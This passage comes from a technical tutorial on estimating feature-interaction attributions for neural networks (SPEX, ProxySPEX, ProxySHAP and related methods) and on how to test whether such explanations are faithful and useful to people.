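For short reviews, Faith-Banzhaf with groups of up to four words also reached 1.00. The advantage of SPEX there is its running time, which stays nearly constant while that of the other indices grows rapidly. On long passages in the reading-comprehension task, SPEX did only slightly better than LIME, and both left about half of the variance unexplained.

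The longest film reviews may be an easier test than their length suggests, because DistilBERT, the model in this experiment, reads at most 512 tokens. Words past that limit probably had no effect on the output.

The number of coefficients that SPEX found fell from an average of 370 for the shortest reviews to 82 for the longest. R² also fell, from 1.00 to 0.71, so SPEX may have missed more of the important interactions in the longer reviews. The lower count therefore does not establish that the number of important interactions stays small as inputs grow.

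### Checking an interaction by changing the words

Kang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini about a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track. The correct answer to "You should not pull the lever" was "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

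*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test in which replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" hardly changed the answers, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is better evidence than a good fit on masked inputs, because the test used ordinary sentences and checked a prediction that could have failed. Replacing four other words would show whether the effect is specific to these four or occurs with any large change to the familiar wording.

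### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls by exploiting a second pattern, which the paper calls hierarchical. When a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups formed by removing one feature usually have large coefficients too. To test this, the researchers ran SPEX on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until it reached an R² above 0.9. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups also had large coefficients.

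The choice of basis explains part of this result. A single AND term of three words has no dividends for smaller groups of those words, but in the Fourier basis it has eight coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three words. A network consisting of one such term would look perfectly hierarchical in the Fourier basis. The finding therefore supports searching from small Fourier groups to larger ones, but it doesn't show that groups with large dividends usually contain smaller groups with large dividends.

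ProxySPEX trains gradient-boosted trees to predict a model's outputs on randomly masked inputs. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. An optional regression on the model's original outputs refines the coefficients it keeps.

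For an input with n features, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂ n model calls. For a 400-word input, that is 6,900 to 27,700 calls. They report that ProxySPEX matched the R² of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. Total time fell less, roughly threefold for film reviews and fivefold for image captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a sparse linear model.

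Trees find hierarchical interactions easily because they split on one feature at a time. After a useful split on "not", a further split on "good" can reveal how the two words interact. If no feature helps on its own, the program has no basis for choosing the first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with artificial functions made of ten coefficients, each for a group of five features, and none for smaller groups. The odd-or-even task has the same structure. SPEX doesn't depend on smaller groups, so it suits such functions better if it has enough calls.

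Butler and colleagues also treated 96 attention heads from three layers of Llama-3.1-8B as players and used accuracy on 120 history questions as the value function. Evaluating 5,000 subsets took about two and a half hours on one graphics card. They used the interactions to decide which heads to remove, and the reduced models answered more of the remaining 111 questions correctly than models reduced with a linear method or by choosing the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in late layers than in early ones, so scoring each head separately is riskier in late layers.

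### Reading interactions off a tree

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also fits boosted trees to sampled coalitions, but it calculates the interaction scores directly from the leaves. Suppose a leaf with output c requires the features in R to be unmasked and those in L to be masked. A group S gets a share only if all its members are in R or L. For the Shapley interaction index, the share is

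c · (−1)^u / [(a + b + 1) · C(a + b, a)],

where u is the number of members of S in L, a is the number of features in R outside S, and b is the number in L outside S. For the tree that we used to calculate Shapley values in the last section, the formula gives:

| Unmasked | Masked | Output | not, good | very, good | not, very |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| – | not, good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
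| good | not, very | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| very, good | not | 4 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| not | good | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | very | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| not, very, good | – | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Sum | | | −3.75 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

In the second row, for example, "not" and "good" have u = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, so their share is 2 · (−1)/2 = −1. The sums are the Shapley interaction scores we calculated earlier from the complete table. Other indices need only a different weight. For the Banzhaf index, the share is c · (−1)^u / 2^(a+b).

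The work for each group is proportional to the size of the tree. A tree of depth d can have up to 4^d Fourier coefficients, which is 4,096 for depth 6 and about a million for depth 10. Reading the leaves was 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than going through the Fourier coefficients, except for some triples in very shallow trees.

The *shapiq* implementation of ProxySPEX also discards the smallest Fourier coefficients, keeping just enough of the largest to account for 95% of the sum of all the squared coefficients. In our example, this would leave four of the eight: those for "not", "good", the pair "not" and "good", and either "very" or the pair "very" and "good", which are tied. Either choice distorts the role of "very". ProxySHAP skips this step and uses the whole tree.

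ProxySHAP's scores have a different weakness. Two features interact in a tree only if both are on the path to the same leaf. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves, with at most 15 pairs of features on the path to each, so 100 trees can give nonzero scores to at most 96,000 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features. A score of exactly zero may therefore mean only that the trees never used the two features together.

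### When to correct the trees

As in RegressionMSR, we can correct the trees' scores by adding the estimated interactions of the prediction errors, which ProxySHAP estimates with the SHAP-IQ formula. The correction removes the trees' bias but adds the noise that we calculated for the constant network, scaled by the size of the prediction errors.

Thies and colleagues prove that, for Shapley interactions of k ≥ 2 features, the variance is at most proportional to

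‖v‖² · n^(k−1) / m,

where ‖v‖ is the largest absolute output and m is the number of calls. They also show that the bound can't be improved in general, using a constant game like our example. With 100 features and 10,000 calls, the ratio n^(k−1)/m is 0.01 for pairs and 1 for triples. Correcting triples at this budget could add an error about as large as the errors that the trees left behind. For single features, the variance grows only with log n, which is why the correction works so reliably for Shapley values.

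The theorem assumes fresh samples, but ProxySHAP reuses the coalitions that trained the trees. Splitting the sample between the two steps made the results worse because each step had less data.

In experiments on 32 tabular datasets, correcting Shapley interactions helped for pairs in games with up to 90 features if the budget was large enough. For triples, the correction made the scores worse in games with more than 30 features, even at large budgets. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend correcting mainly below 30 features, or if the number of calls is much larger than n^(k−1). For Banzhaf interactions, the variance grows only with √n for a given group size, but with more than about 35 features, 35,000 calls were too few to make correcting pairs worthwhile.

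### The comparison on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and permutation sampling on 54 datasets with 12 to 1,776 features, explaining 30 inputs from each. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by a factor of ten or more. KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes did better on pairwise interactions when the dataset had 33 to 36 features and the budget was large. A simple regression with interaction terms was competitive with the trees as a proxy, and occasionally better, but it becomes too slow with many features or large groups.

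Testing the accuracy of these methods requires exact scores, which are hard to get for large networks. For tabular datasets with more than 25 features, the model was a set of boosted trees, and the exact scores were computed from its leaves. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour a tree proxy. ProxySHAP was also the most accurate method for models that weren't trees, but the largest neural network with exact scores had only 35 features. The results for more than 1,000 features therefore show how well a tree proxy approximates a tree model.

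With more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth 3 worked much better than the default of 100 trees of depth 6.

### Matching images and captions

The clearest test on a larger neural network used CLIP, where an interaction can link a word in the caption to a part of the image. FIxLIP estimates these interactions by fitting a regression with a term for each feature and each pair of features. With 72 features, there are 2,628 scores to estimate, so 1,000 model calls provide fewer observations than unknowns.

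Thies and colleagues explained 200 image–caption pairs with 60 to 72 players each, using 1,000 to 100,000 calls. They had no exact scores to compare with, so they added the features to the input from the most to the least important, then deleted them in the same order. With a good explanation, the match score should rise quickly as features are added and fall quickly as they are deleted. By this measure, ProxySHAP was better than FIxLIP and ProxySPEX for the same computation time. Correcting the trees took about ten times as long and didn't improve the results. For the version of CLIP with smaller image patches, they considered only pairs among 72 players selected by a greedy search, so this test doesn't measure how well the method works on the full set of patches.

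CLIP also lets us get more outputs from each call, because it processes the image and the caption separately and compares them only at the end. We can therefore combine every masked image with every masked caption. In one test, 1,000 CLIP calls gave about 26,000 outputs this way. ProxySHAP was still useful when few calls were allowed. Most vision-language models mix image and text much earlier, so this shortcut doesn't work for them.

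### Inputs small enough for the complete table

With about 20 features or fewer, we may be able to run the network on every coalition, but calculating an interaction index from the resulting outputs can then become the bottleneck. For example, the exact Faith-Shap routine in *shapiq* builds a weight matrix with 2^n rows and columns for n features, which takes 34 gigabytes of memory when n is 16.

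Kim and Lee avoid this matrix in *TT-FSI*. In the Faith-Shap formula, the weight of a dividend I(T) in the score of S depends only on how many features S and T each contain. Their program therefore goes through the features one at a time and keeps a running count for each set. Mathematically, this is a tensor train, a chain of small tables that together represent a huge one.

With 14 features, the program took 25 milliseconds to score groups of up to three, compared with 2 seconds for *shapiq*. With 20 features it took 8 seconds, while *shapiq* ran out of memory at 16. Kim and Lee put the practical limit at about 25 features, because the program still needs the complete table. Filling the table for 20 features takes hours, so the faster calculation saves little time overall unless the model is very fast. It is more useful for producing exact scores to test sampling methods against.

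AND-OR extraction also needs the complete table, which is why its users choose only about ten features. A Fourier surrogate could extend it to longer inputs, since Butler and colleagues give a conversion to OR effects as well:

I_or(T) = −(−2)^|T| Σ_{S⊇T} (−1)^|S| F(S), for any non-empty T.

For "not" and "good", this gives −4 · (−0.9375 − 0.1875) = 4.5, the same value as in our list with only OR terms. One could divide the surrogate's coefficients between AND and OR terms instead of dividing the network's outputs. The list would then match the surrogate exactly, but it would match the network only as well as the surrogate does, with an R² of 0.71 for the longest film reviews.

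### Costs and warning signs

The table gives rough limits from these experiments. "Calls" means outputs for one explained input, and k is the largest group size.

| Method | Feasible features | Calls | Group size | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND-OR extraction | about 10 | 2^n | any | matches every output within the chosen tolerance, but the list isn't unique |
| complete table with TT-FSI | 20 to 25 | 2^n | any chosen k | exact Faith-Shap scores |
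| SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ | tens for useful accuracy | any budget | usually 2 or 3 | SHAP-IQ is right on average but noisy; SVARM-IQ is less noisy |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | tens | more than the number of groups | usually 2 | none if there are fewer calls than groups |
| SPEX | about 1,000 | 16,000 to 43,000 at the usual setting | about 5 | finds a group that is alone in its bin if its size plus the number of wrong signs is at most 5 |
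| ProxySPEX | hundreds | 2 to 8 times n·log₂ n | up to the tree depth | none |
| ProxySHAP, uncorrected | more than 1,000 | any budget | up to the tree depth | exact for the trees, not the network |
| ProxySHAP, corrected | below 30, or more with many calls | much more than n^(k−1) | usually 2 | exact once it has seen every coalition |

A low R² on new masks is the clearest sign that the budget was too small or that the method can't represent the network's interactions. If R² is negative, the explanation predicts worse than the average output would. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, Shapley-Taylor scores with groups of up to three words had an average R² of −711 on film reviews of 16 to 31 words. How much a negative R² matters depends on the purpose of the index, however. Shapley values also had a negative R² on long texts, but they aren't designed to predict half-masked inputs.

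If R² is high on the masks used for fitting but low on new ones, the method has fitted noise, and more calls should narrow the gap. If doubling the calls changes neither R² nor the largest interactions, the problem is more likely to be the method itself. For example, its trees can't find a group whose smaller subsets have no effect. A large difference between corrected and uncorrected ProxySHAP scores is also a warning, although it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

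We can also check a reported interaction directly. For a pair, four calls measure the discrete derivative in one context, so 50 random contexts take 200 calls and give a standard error. If we mask or unmask each of the other words at random, the average estimates the Banzhaf interaction. For a group of four, such as the words in the trolley problem, each context takes 16 calls. We can use these checks to confirm or reject reported interactions, but not to find ones the search missed.

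## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The Shapley values of "not very good" are exact and satisfy all four axioms. Yet adding the values of "very" and "good" to predict the score of "very good" gives 1.5, while the network returns 4. An explanation can meet one standard and fail another, so we have to choose a standard before we test it.

### Axioms, faithfulness and usefulness

Axioms are properties of the rule that produces the scores, so we can prove that the Shapley value satisfies efficiency without running a network. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and the behaviour of one network, so testing it requires model calls or access to the weights. Usefulness depends on people, for example on whether the explanation helps them predict the network's decisions.

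None of these three properties guarantees another. The closest additive model for our phrase violates the efficiency axiom but predicts the masked outputs better than the Shapley values do. A list of all 1,023 AND terms for ten words reproduces every output, but few people could use it because it is so long. If a bird classifier relies on the background but its heatmap highlights the beak, the heatmap may help a novice name the bird even though it misrepresents how the classifier works.

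### Predicting the output on new masks

The most direct test of faithfulness is to use the explanation as a predictor. For a masked input S, we add the scores of all the features and groups inside S to the fully masked output, which gives a prediction v̂(S). We then compare the predictions with the network's outputs:

R² = 1 − Σ [v(S) − v̂(S)]² / Σ [v(S) − v̄]²,

where v̄ is the average output. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the explanation does no better than always predicting the average. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 test masks for each input. "Not very good" has only eight coalitions, so we can use them all:

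| Words left unmasked | Network | Shapley prediction | Squared error | Faith-Shap prediction, with pairs | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −3 | 4 | −0.75 | 0.0625 |
| very | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| good | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.0625 |
| not, very | −1 | −2.5 | 2.25 | −1.25 | 0.0625 |
| not, good | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2.25 | 0.0625 |
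| very, good | 4 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 | 0.0625 |
| not, very, good | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 13.75 | | 0.375 |

The outputs average 0.0625, and their squared distances from that average add up to 28.22. R² is therefore 1 − 13.75/28.22 = 0.51 for the Shapley values and 1 − 0.375/28.22 = 0.99 for second-order Faith-Shap. The closest additive model reaches 0.70, so any explanation with one score per word leaves at least 0.30 unexplained. The Shapley values leave 0.49 unexplained, and the additional 0.19 comes from the Shapley weights.

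The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because Faith-Shap uses six scores to fit just eight outputs. On a longer text, we would check that R² stays high on masks that weren't used in the fit.

R² also depends on how many features the test masks hide. Occlusion scores describe what happens when we remove one word from the full phrase, so we can use them to predict an output by starting at −1.5 and subtracting the scores of the masked words. Whether they beat the Shapley values depends on how often we keep each word:

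| Explanation | R² if we keep each word half the time | R² if we keep each word nine times in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion scores | −0.37 | 0.91 |
| Faith-Shap with pairs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) uses a measure called p-faithfulness, where p explicitly sets the share of features that the masks keep. We need to know this share to interpret a reported R².

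### Insertion and deletion curves

Many papers test only the ranking of the features. For a deletion curve, we remove features from the full input, starting with the one that supports the prediction most, and record the output after each step. For an insertion curve, we start with the fully masked input and add features in the same order. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. For images, researchers often call the deletion test pixel flipping.

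The network classifies "not very good" as negative, so we reverse the sign of its score and rank the words by how much they support the negative class:

| Ranking | Outputs under insertion | Outputs under deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley: not, very, good | 0, 1, 1, 1.5 | 1.5, −4, −2, 0 |
| Occlusion: not, good, very | 0, 1, 2, 1.5 | 1.5, −4, 0, 0 |

The occlusion ranking does better under insertion, and the Shapley ranking does better under deletion. Neither curve depends on the sizes of the scores. If we multiplied the score of "not" by 100, both curves would stay the same, although the scores would no longer add up to the output.

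For images, a deletion curve can also be steep because removing pixels damages the picture. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking random pixels also lowers the output quickly, at least at first. Masking them leaves scattered holes, which make the image unlike the training data. Some attribution methods also select isolated pixels, so they can look better than methods that select connected regions. A fair control removes random regions of the same size and shape as those the method selects.

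Explanations with interactions need a different deletion test, because the best features to remove together may not be the highest-scoring ones. For example, removing only one of two interchangeable words has no effect. Butler and colleagues therefore use the explanation to find the r features whose joint removal should change the output most, then remove them from the real input. Removing the features that *ProxySPEX* selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by methods with one score per feature. The measure divides the change by the original output, so it can become very large when that output is close to zero.

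### Why the choice of masking can decide the winner

Many methods use masking to compute explanations, and these tests use masking again to judge those explanations. If a method uses the same masking as the test, it has an advantage over methods that don't.

The earlier example with two features that always agree shows how large the advantage can be. The model uses only the first feature, which gets all the credit with marginal masking but only half of it with conditional masking. Both sets of scores are exact, so any difference in R² comes from the masking:

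| Explanation | R² on marginally masked inputs | R² on conditionally masked inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal Shapley values | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Each explanation scores better than the other under its own masking. A benchmark that used only one of the two maskings would appear to settle whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data, but the choice of masking would have determined the result.

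Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, studied this problem for images, where the replacement for a removed region can range from an average colour to newly generated content. They found that different replacements led to contradictory rankings of the attribution methods. To address this, they combine two curves, one from removing the most influential features first and one from removing the least influential first. If any removal makes the image unrecognisable, both curves fall, so the difference between them depends more on how the attribution method ranked the features. They report consistent rankings of the methods across 40 replacement strategies.

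A simpler precaution is to fix the test in advance and then repeat it with another mask. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents an attribution method for a family of vision models, used average-colour replacement as its main test, fixed before the evaluation on 1,000 held-out images, and repeated the test with blurred pixels. If the main test weren't fixed in advance, a researcher could try several masks and publish only the one on which the new method wins.

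### Retraining without the important features

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with unfamiliar images. We mask the top-ranked features in every training and test example, train a new network on the masked data, and measure its accuracy. The new network has seen masked inputs in training, so a fall in accuracy should come from lost information. As a control, we mask the same number of random features. An attribution method fails if accuracy falls no further than in the control. Many popular methods failed, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). The ranking of the methods also varied between datasets.

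Because ROAR retrains the model after removing features, it measures which features carry information that no other feature can replace, not which features the original model uses. In the example above, the original model depends entirely on the first feature. If we remove that feature and retrain, the new model can use the second feature and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a poor score to an explanation that credits only the first feature, although that explanation is right about the original model.

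The masks can also reveal the class. Suppose an attribution method removes a round region from every picture of a ball and a long one from every picture of a baseball bat. A new network trained on these pictures can learn to identify the class from the shape of the hole, so its accuracy hardly falls, even though no ball or bat is left. The test also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a new network for each method and each share of removed features. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that pixel-based evaluations can take too much computation to be practical and that different evaluations rank the methods differently.

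### Randomising the network

Another test takes less computation and checks whether the explanation depends on the network at all. We replace the trained weights with random ones, either in all layers at once or one layer at a time, and explain the same input again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't describe what the network learned. In a related test, we train a network on randomly shuffled labels and check whether its explanations differ from those of the original.

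Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced both checks in 2018. The best-known failure is guided backpropagation, an older method that changes how gradients pass through ReLU units. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, it fails both checks, while plain gradients, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients pass both. They add that the result can depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset.

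Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a program that gave each feature a random number seeded with the network's weights would also pass. Methods such as KernelSHAP compute scores from the network's outputs alone, so their scores change whenever randomisation changes those outputs enough. The check is most informative for methods that pass a signal backwards through the layers and may mainly be highlighting edges in the image.

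### Planting the right answer

If we build the data ourselves, we can know which features a correct explanation should contain. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial birds whose parts can be removed without leaving a hole. An evaluator can remove the beak, measure how much the model's output changes, and compare that change with the score the explanation gave the beak.

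For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues that uses shortcuts. The researchers add a word to the training data that reveals the label, train a model, and confirm that the model relies on the word. A good attribution method should then rank that word near the top. Without the confirmation, a faithful explanation could fail the test, because a network may not use the added word and may solve the task some other way.

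*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) therefore separates the interactions planted in the data from those that the model learned. Thies and colleagues put interactions directly into some of their test games by drawing random dividends, which gives exact interaction scores to compare with, even for many features. Such games test how accurately a program estimates an index, but not whether the index is the right one for a given question.

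Human annotations are a poorer substitute. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* summarises a study of chest X-rays in which all seven heatmap methods did significantly worse than radiologists. This matters to a hospital that wants to use the heatmaps to find disease, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps were unfaithful. The networks may have relied on something outside the diseased region, in which case a faithful heatmap would also disagree with the radiologists.

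### When methods disagree

People often compare several methods and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. To judge disagreement, they looked mainly at the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw sizes of the scores could not be compared across methods.

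The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs:

| Comparison | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| news articles, top 11 words, most pairs of methods | share of words with the same rank in both lists | below 0.1 |
| criminal-risk data with seven features | pairs of methods with a negative rank correlation on several inputs | 10 of 15 |
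| photographs divided into segments, LIME and KernelSHAP | rank correlation | 0.90 |
| photographs, single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | rank correlation | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. The last two rows may differ partly because of the choice of features, since a few large segments are much easier to rank consistently than thousands of pixels.

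Agreement between methods can also mislead. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP and two gradient methods on the latents of GPT-2 and found that the methods agreed more with each other than with the causal effects. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a benchmark on detecting floods in radar images, also warns that methods in close agreement can all be wrong.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. This is why the Shapley value and the occlusion score of "good" have opposite signs in our phrase. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their masking and baselines, and then measuring each method's sampling error with a larger budget. They treat the methods as disagreeing about the network only if all of these match.

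*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) controls for sampling error by running the same explainer on the same input with different random seeds. It counts a change in the scores as large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes that the seeds alone produce. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) instead concerns differences between models. Models of different types can make equivalent predictions but have different attributions, and each attribution may be right about its own model.

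Most practitioners in one online study had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of such explanations and asked which one they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

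### Whether explanations help people

Researchers often assume that a more faithful explanation gives people a better understanding of the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 participants, who had to predict how an AI would classify a curve. Each curve contained a planted peak (class A) or valley (class B) among random fluctuations of similar size. A heatmap highlighted part of the curve, and the researchers shifted the highlight so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the planted feature. After 20 practice curves with feedback, the participants classified 20 more without it:

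| Overlap of the highlight with the planted feature | Correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give a score of 50%. The difference in scores between participants shown 100% and 85% accurate highlights was inconclusive, and the difference between 70% and 55% was too small to matter. Errors in the highlights mainly reduced the number of people who did well. In the two groups with the least accurate highlights, no participant got more than 75% right. But even with perfect highlights, many participants scored close to 50%.

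Baer and colleagues simulated the classifier, which gave them exact control over correctness but made the task simpler than explaining a real network. Their heatmaps also highlighted regions without showing whether they supported class A or B. Signed scores might help users more. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that every small gain in faithfulness helps users.

The participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only in the group with perfect highlights, so the ratings were an unreliable guide to whether an explanation helped. Studies that measure preference can therefore show which explanation people like, but not whether it improves their predictions. In *CafGa* (2025), for example, participants created attributions by grouping the words of a text themselves, and experts then chose the most helpful explanation from sets that also contained automatic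 ones.

Earlier studies with real attribution methods found little connection between faithfulness scores and human performance. Baer and colleagues describe one by Julien Colin and colleagues in which people learned to predict image classifiers' outputs from heatmaps. People's performance had no clear link to the heatmaps' measured correctness, and on some datasets the link was negative. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) also reports experiments in which explanations of single predictions were not significantly better than showing the model's confidence.

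People can also use explanations to correct a model. Sarpong and Commey describe training methods in which experts mark irrelevant features and a penalty discourages the network from responding to them. Success is easy to measure because the network should stop using those features and stay accurate on data that lacks them. However, wrong explanations can do harm. In a bird-identification study that Baer and colleagues summarise, deliberately misleading explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts.

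There is much less evidence about interactions. *FINCH* (2025), a tool for displaying them, based its requirements on the literature and on discussions with three machine-learning experts, who wanted to see whether each interaction raised or lowered the prediction. Including interactions also makes an explanation longer, and in a study with 100 participants described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied. A good experiment would give one group scores for single features and another group the same scores plus the few largest interactions, then test both groups on phrases like "very good" and "not good".

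### Features that guarantee the prediction

Sufficiency provides a guarantee instead of scores. If a set of features is sufficient, fixing them keeps the predicted class the same under every permitted change to the others. In our phrase, "not" alone is sufficient for the negative class if the only permitted change is masking words. Some evaluations use "sufficiency" for a weaker test that keeps only the top-ranked features and runs the model once, which checks one altered input rather than all the permitted ones.

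The entire input is always sufficient, so we look for the smallest sufficient set of features. This is easy for a neural additive model, which has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. Suppose the total is 3, a positive total means approval, and changing the three features can lower the total by at most 0.5, 1 and 4, respectively. The first two can vary freely, since together they lower the total by at most 1.5. Changing the third could reverse the decision, so it alone is the smallest sufficient set. The worst-case numbers come from a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs.

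Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study such models with added terms for groups of features. The damage from changing one feature then depends on which others can change, so we can no longer just sort the features. They prove that finding the smallest set is as hard as it is for general neural networks, even if each term involves at most a constant number of features. Under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of verifier calls isn't enough in the worst case. They also infer that the number must be exponential, which doesn't follow from this kind of hardness alone.

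One way around the problem is a stricter definition, strong sufficiency, which lets each term choose its own worst case. Their example has three binary features with the values (1, 0, 1) and two terms. We fix the first and third features and let the second vary:

| Second feature | Term for features 1 and 2 | Term for features 2 and 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

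The total is 1 either way, so the two fixed features are sufficient. But if each term may use its own value for the second feature, the worst total is −2 − 2 = −4, and the set is not strongly sufficient. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, though it may include more features than necessary. The stricter definition lets the program bound each term separately, and the number of rounds of verifier calls grows only linearly with the size of the model.

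The other solution keeps the ordinary definition but requires the interactions to form small, separate clusters. The program treats each cluster as a single term and finds the smallest sufficient set exactly. Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine tabular datasets against two greedy methods, which free one feature at a time as long as the guarantee holds. The sizes are average percentages of the features:

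| Dataset | Smallest set | Better greedy method | Time for the smallest set | Faster greedy method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELOC (home loans) | 21.1% | 55.2% | 710 s | 2,991 s |
| German Credit | 31.3% | 54.8% | 216 s | 1,620 s |
| COMPAS | 19.7% | 23.7% | 40 s | 168 s |
| California Housing | 15.7% | 15.8% | 50 s | 10 s |

The exact method produced the smallest sets on all nine datasets and was faster on seven. With strong sufficiency, the sets were the smallest on only four.

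These guarantees cover only inputs within a distance of 0.1 of the original. On a breast cancer dataset, the smallest set contained 1.6% of the features on average. If the data had 30 features, as in the standard version, that is about half a feature per patient, so the smallest set would have been empty for at least half of the patients. An empty set means that no permitted change could alter the prediction, which is useful to know but doesn't explain the prediction.

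The method also needs a model with this additive structure, so a bank that already uses an ordinary neural network would have to replace it. For bicycle rentals, allowing interactions among up to four features instead of only pairs raised the model's accuracy slightly, from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the program had much more trouble finishing.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. A report on the second-order Faith-Shap scores of "not very good" could fill it in as follows, assuming that a padding token replaces each masked word:

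| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model and output | the invented sentiment network; its score, positive for praise |
| Features and display | three words; signed scores without rescaling |
| Baseline | a padding token |
| Value function | the score with the masked words replaced, one model call per coalition |
| Sampling | all eight coalitions |
| Axioms | linearity, symmetry, null player and efficiency |
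| Approximation error | none |
| Randomisation check | how much the scores change with random weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | R² of 0.99 over all coalitions, equally weighted; change in the scores when "really" replaces "very" |
| Known problems | no separate score for the three-word effect of −1.5; masked phrases such as "not very" are unnatural |

The list is short enough to include with any published heatmap. One of Sarpong and Commey's examples covers a credit-risk model with 14 features in a single paragraph, which includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

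Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist for single-feature scores, so explanations that involve groups of features need a few more entries. For an interaction index, the report should add the index's name and the largest group size. For an AND-OR list, it should add the cutoff, the permitted error and how much the terms change when the extraction starts from different offsets. If a search program found the interactions, the report should give R² on masks that the program didn't use, and the share of features those masks kept. The checklist also doesn't cover evidence from users, so anyone who claims that an explanation helps people should say what those people had to predict or correct, and how well they did without the explanation.
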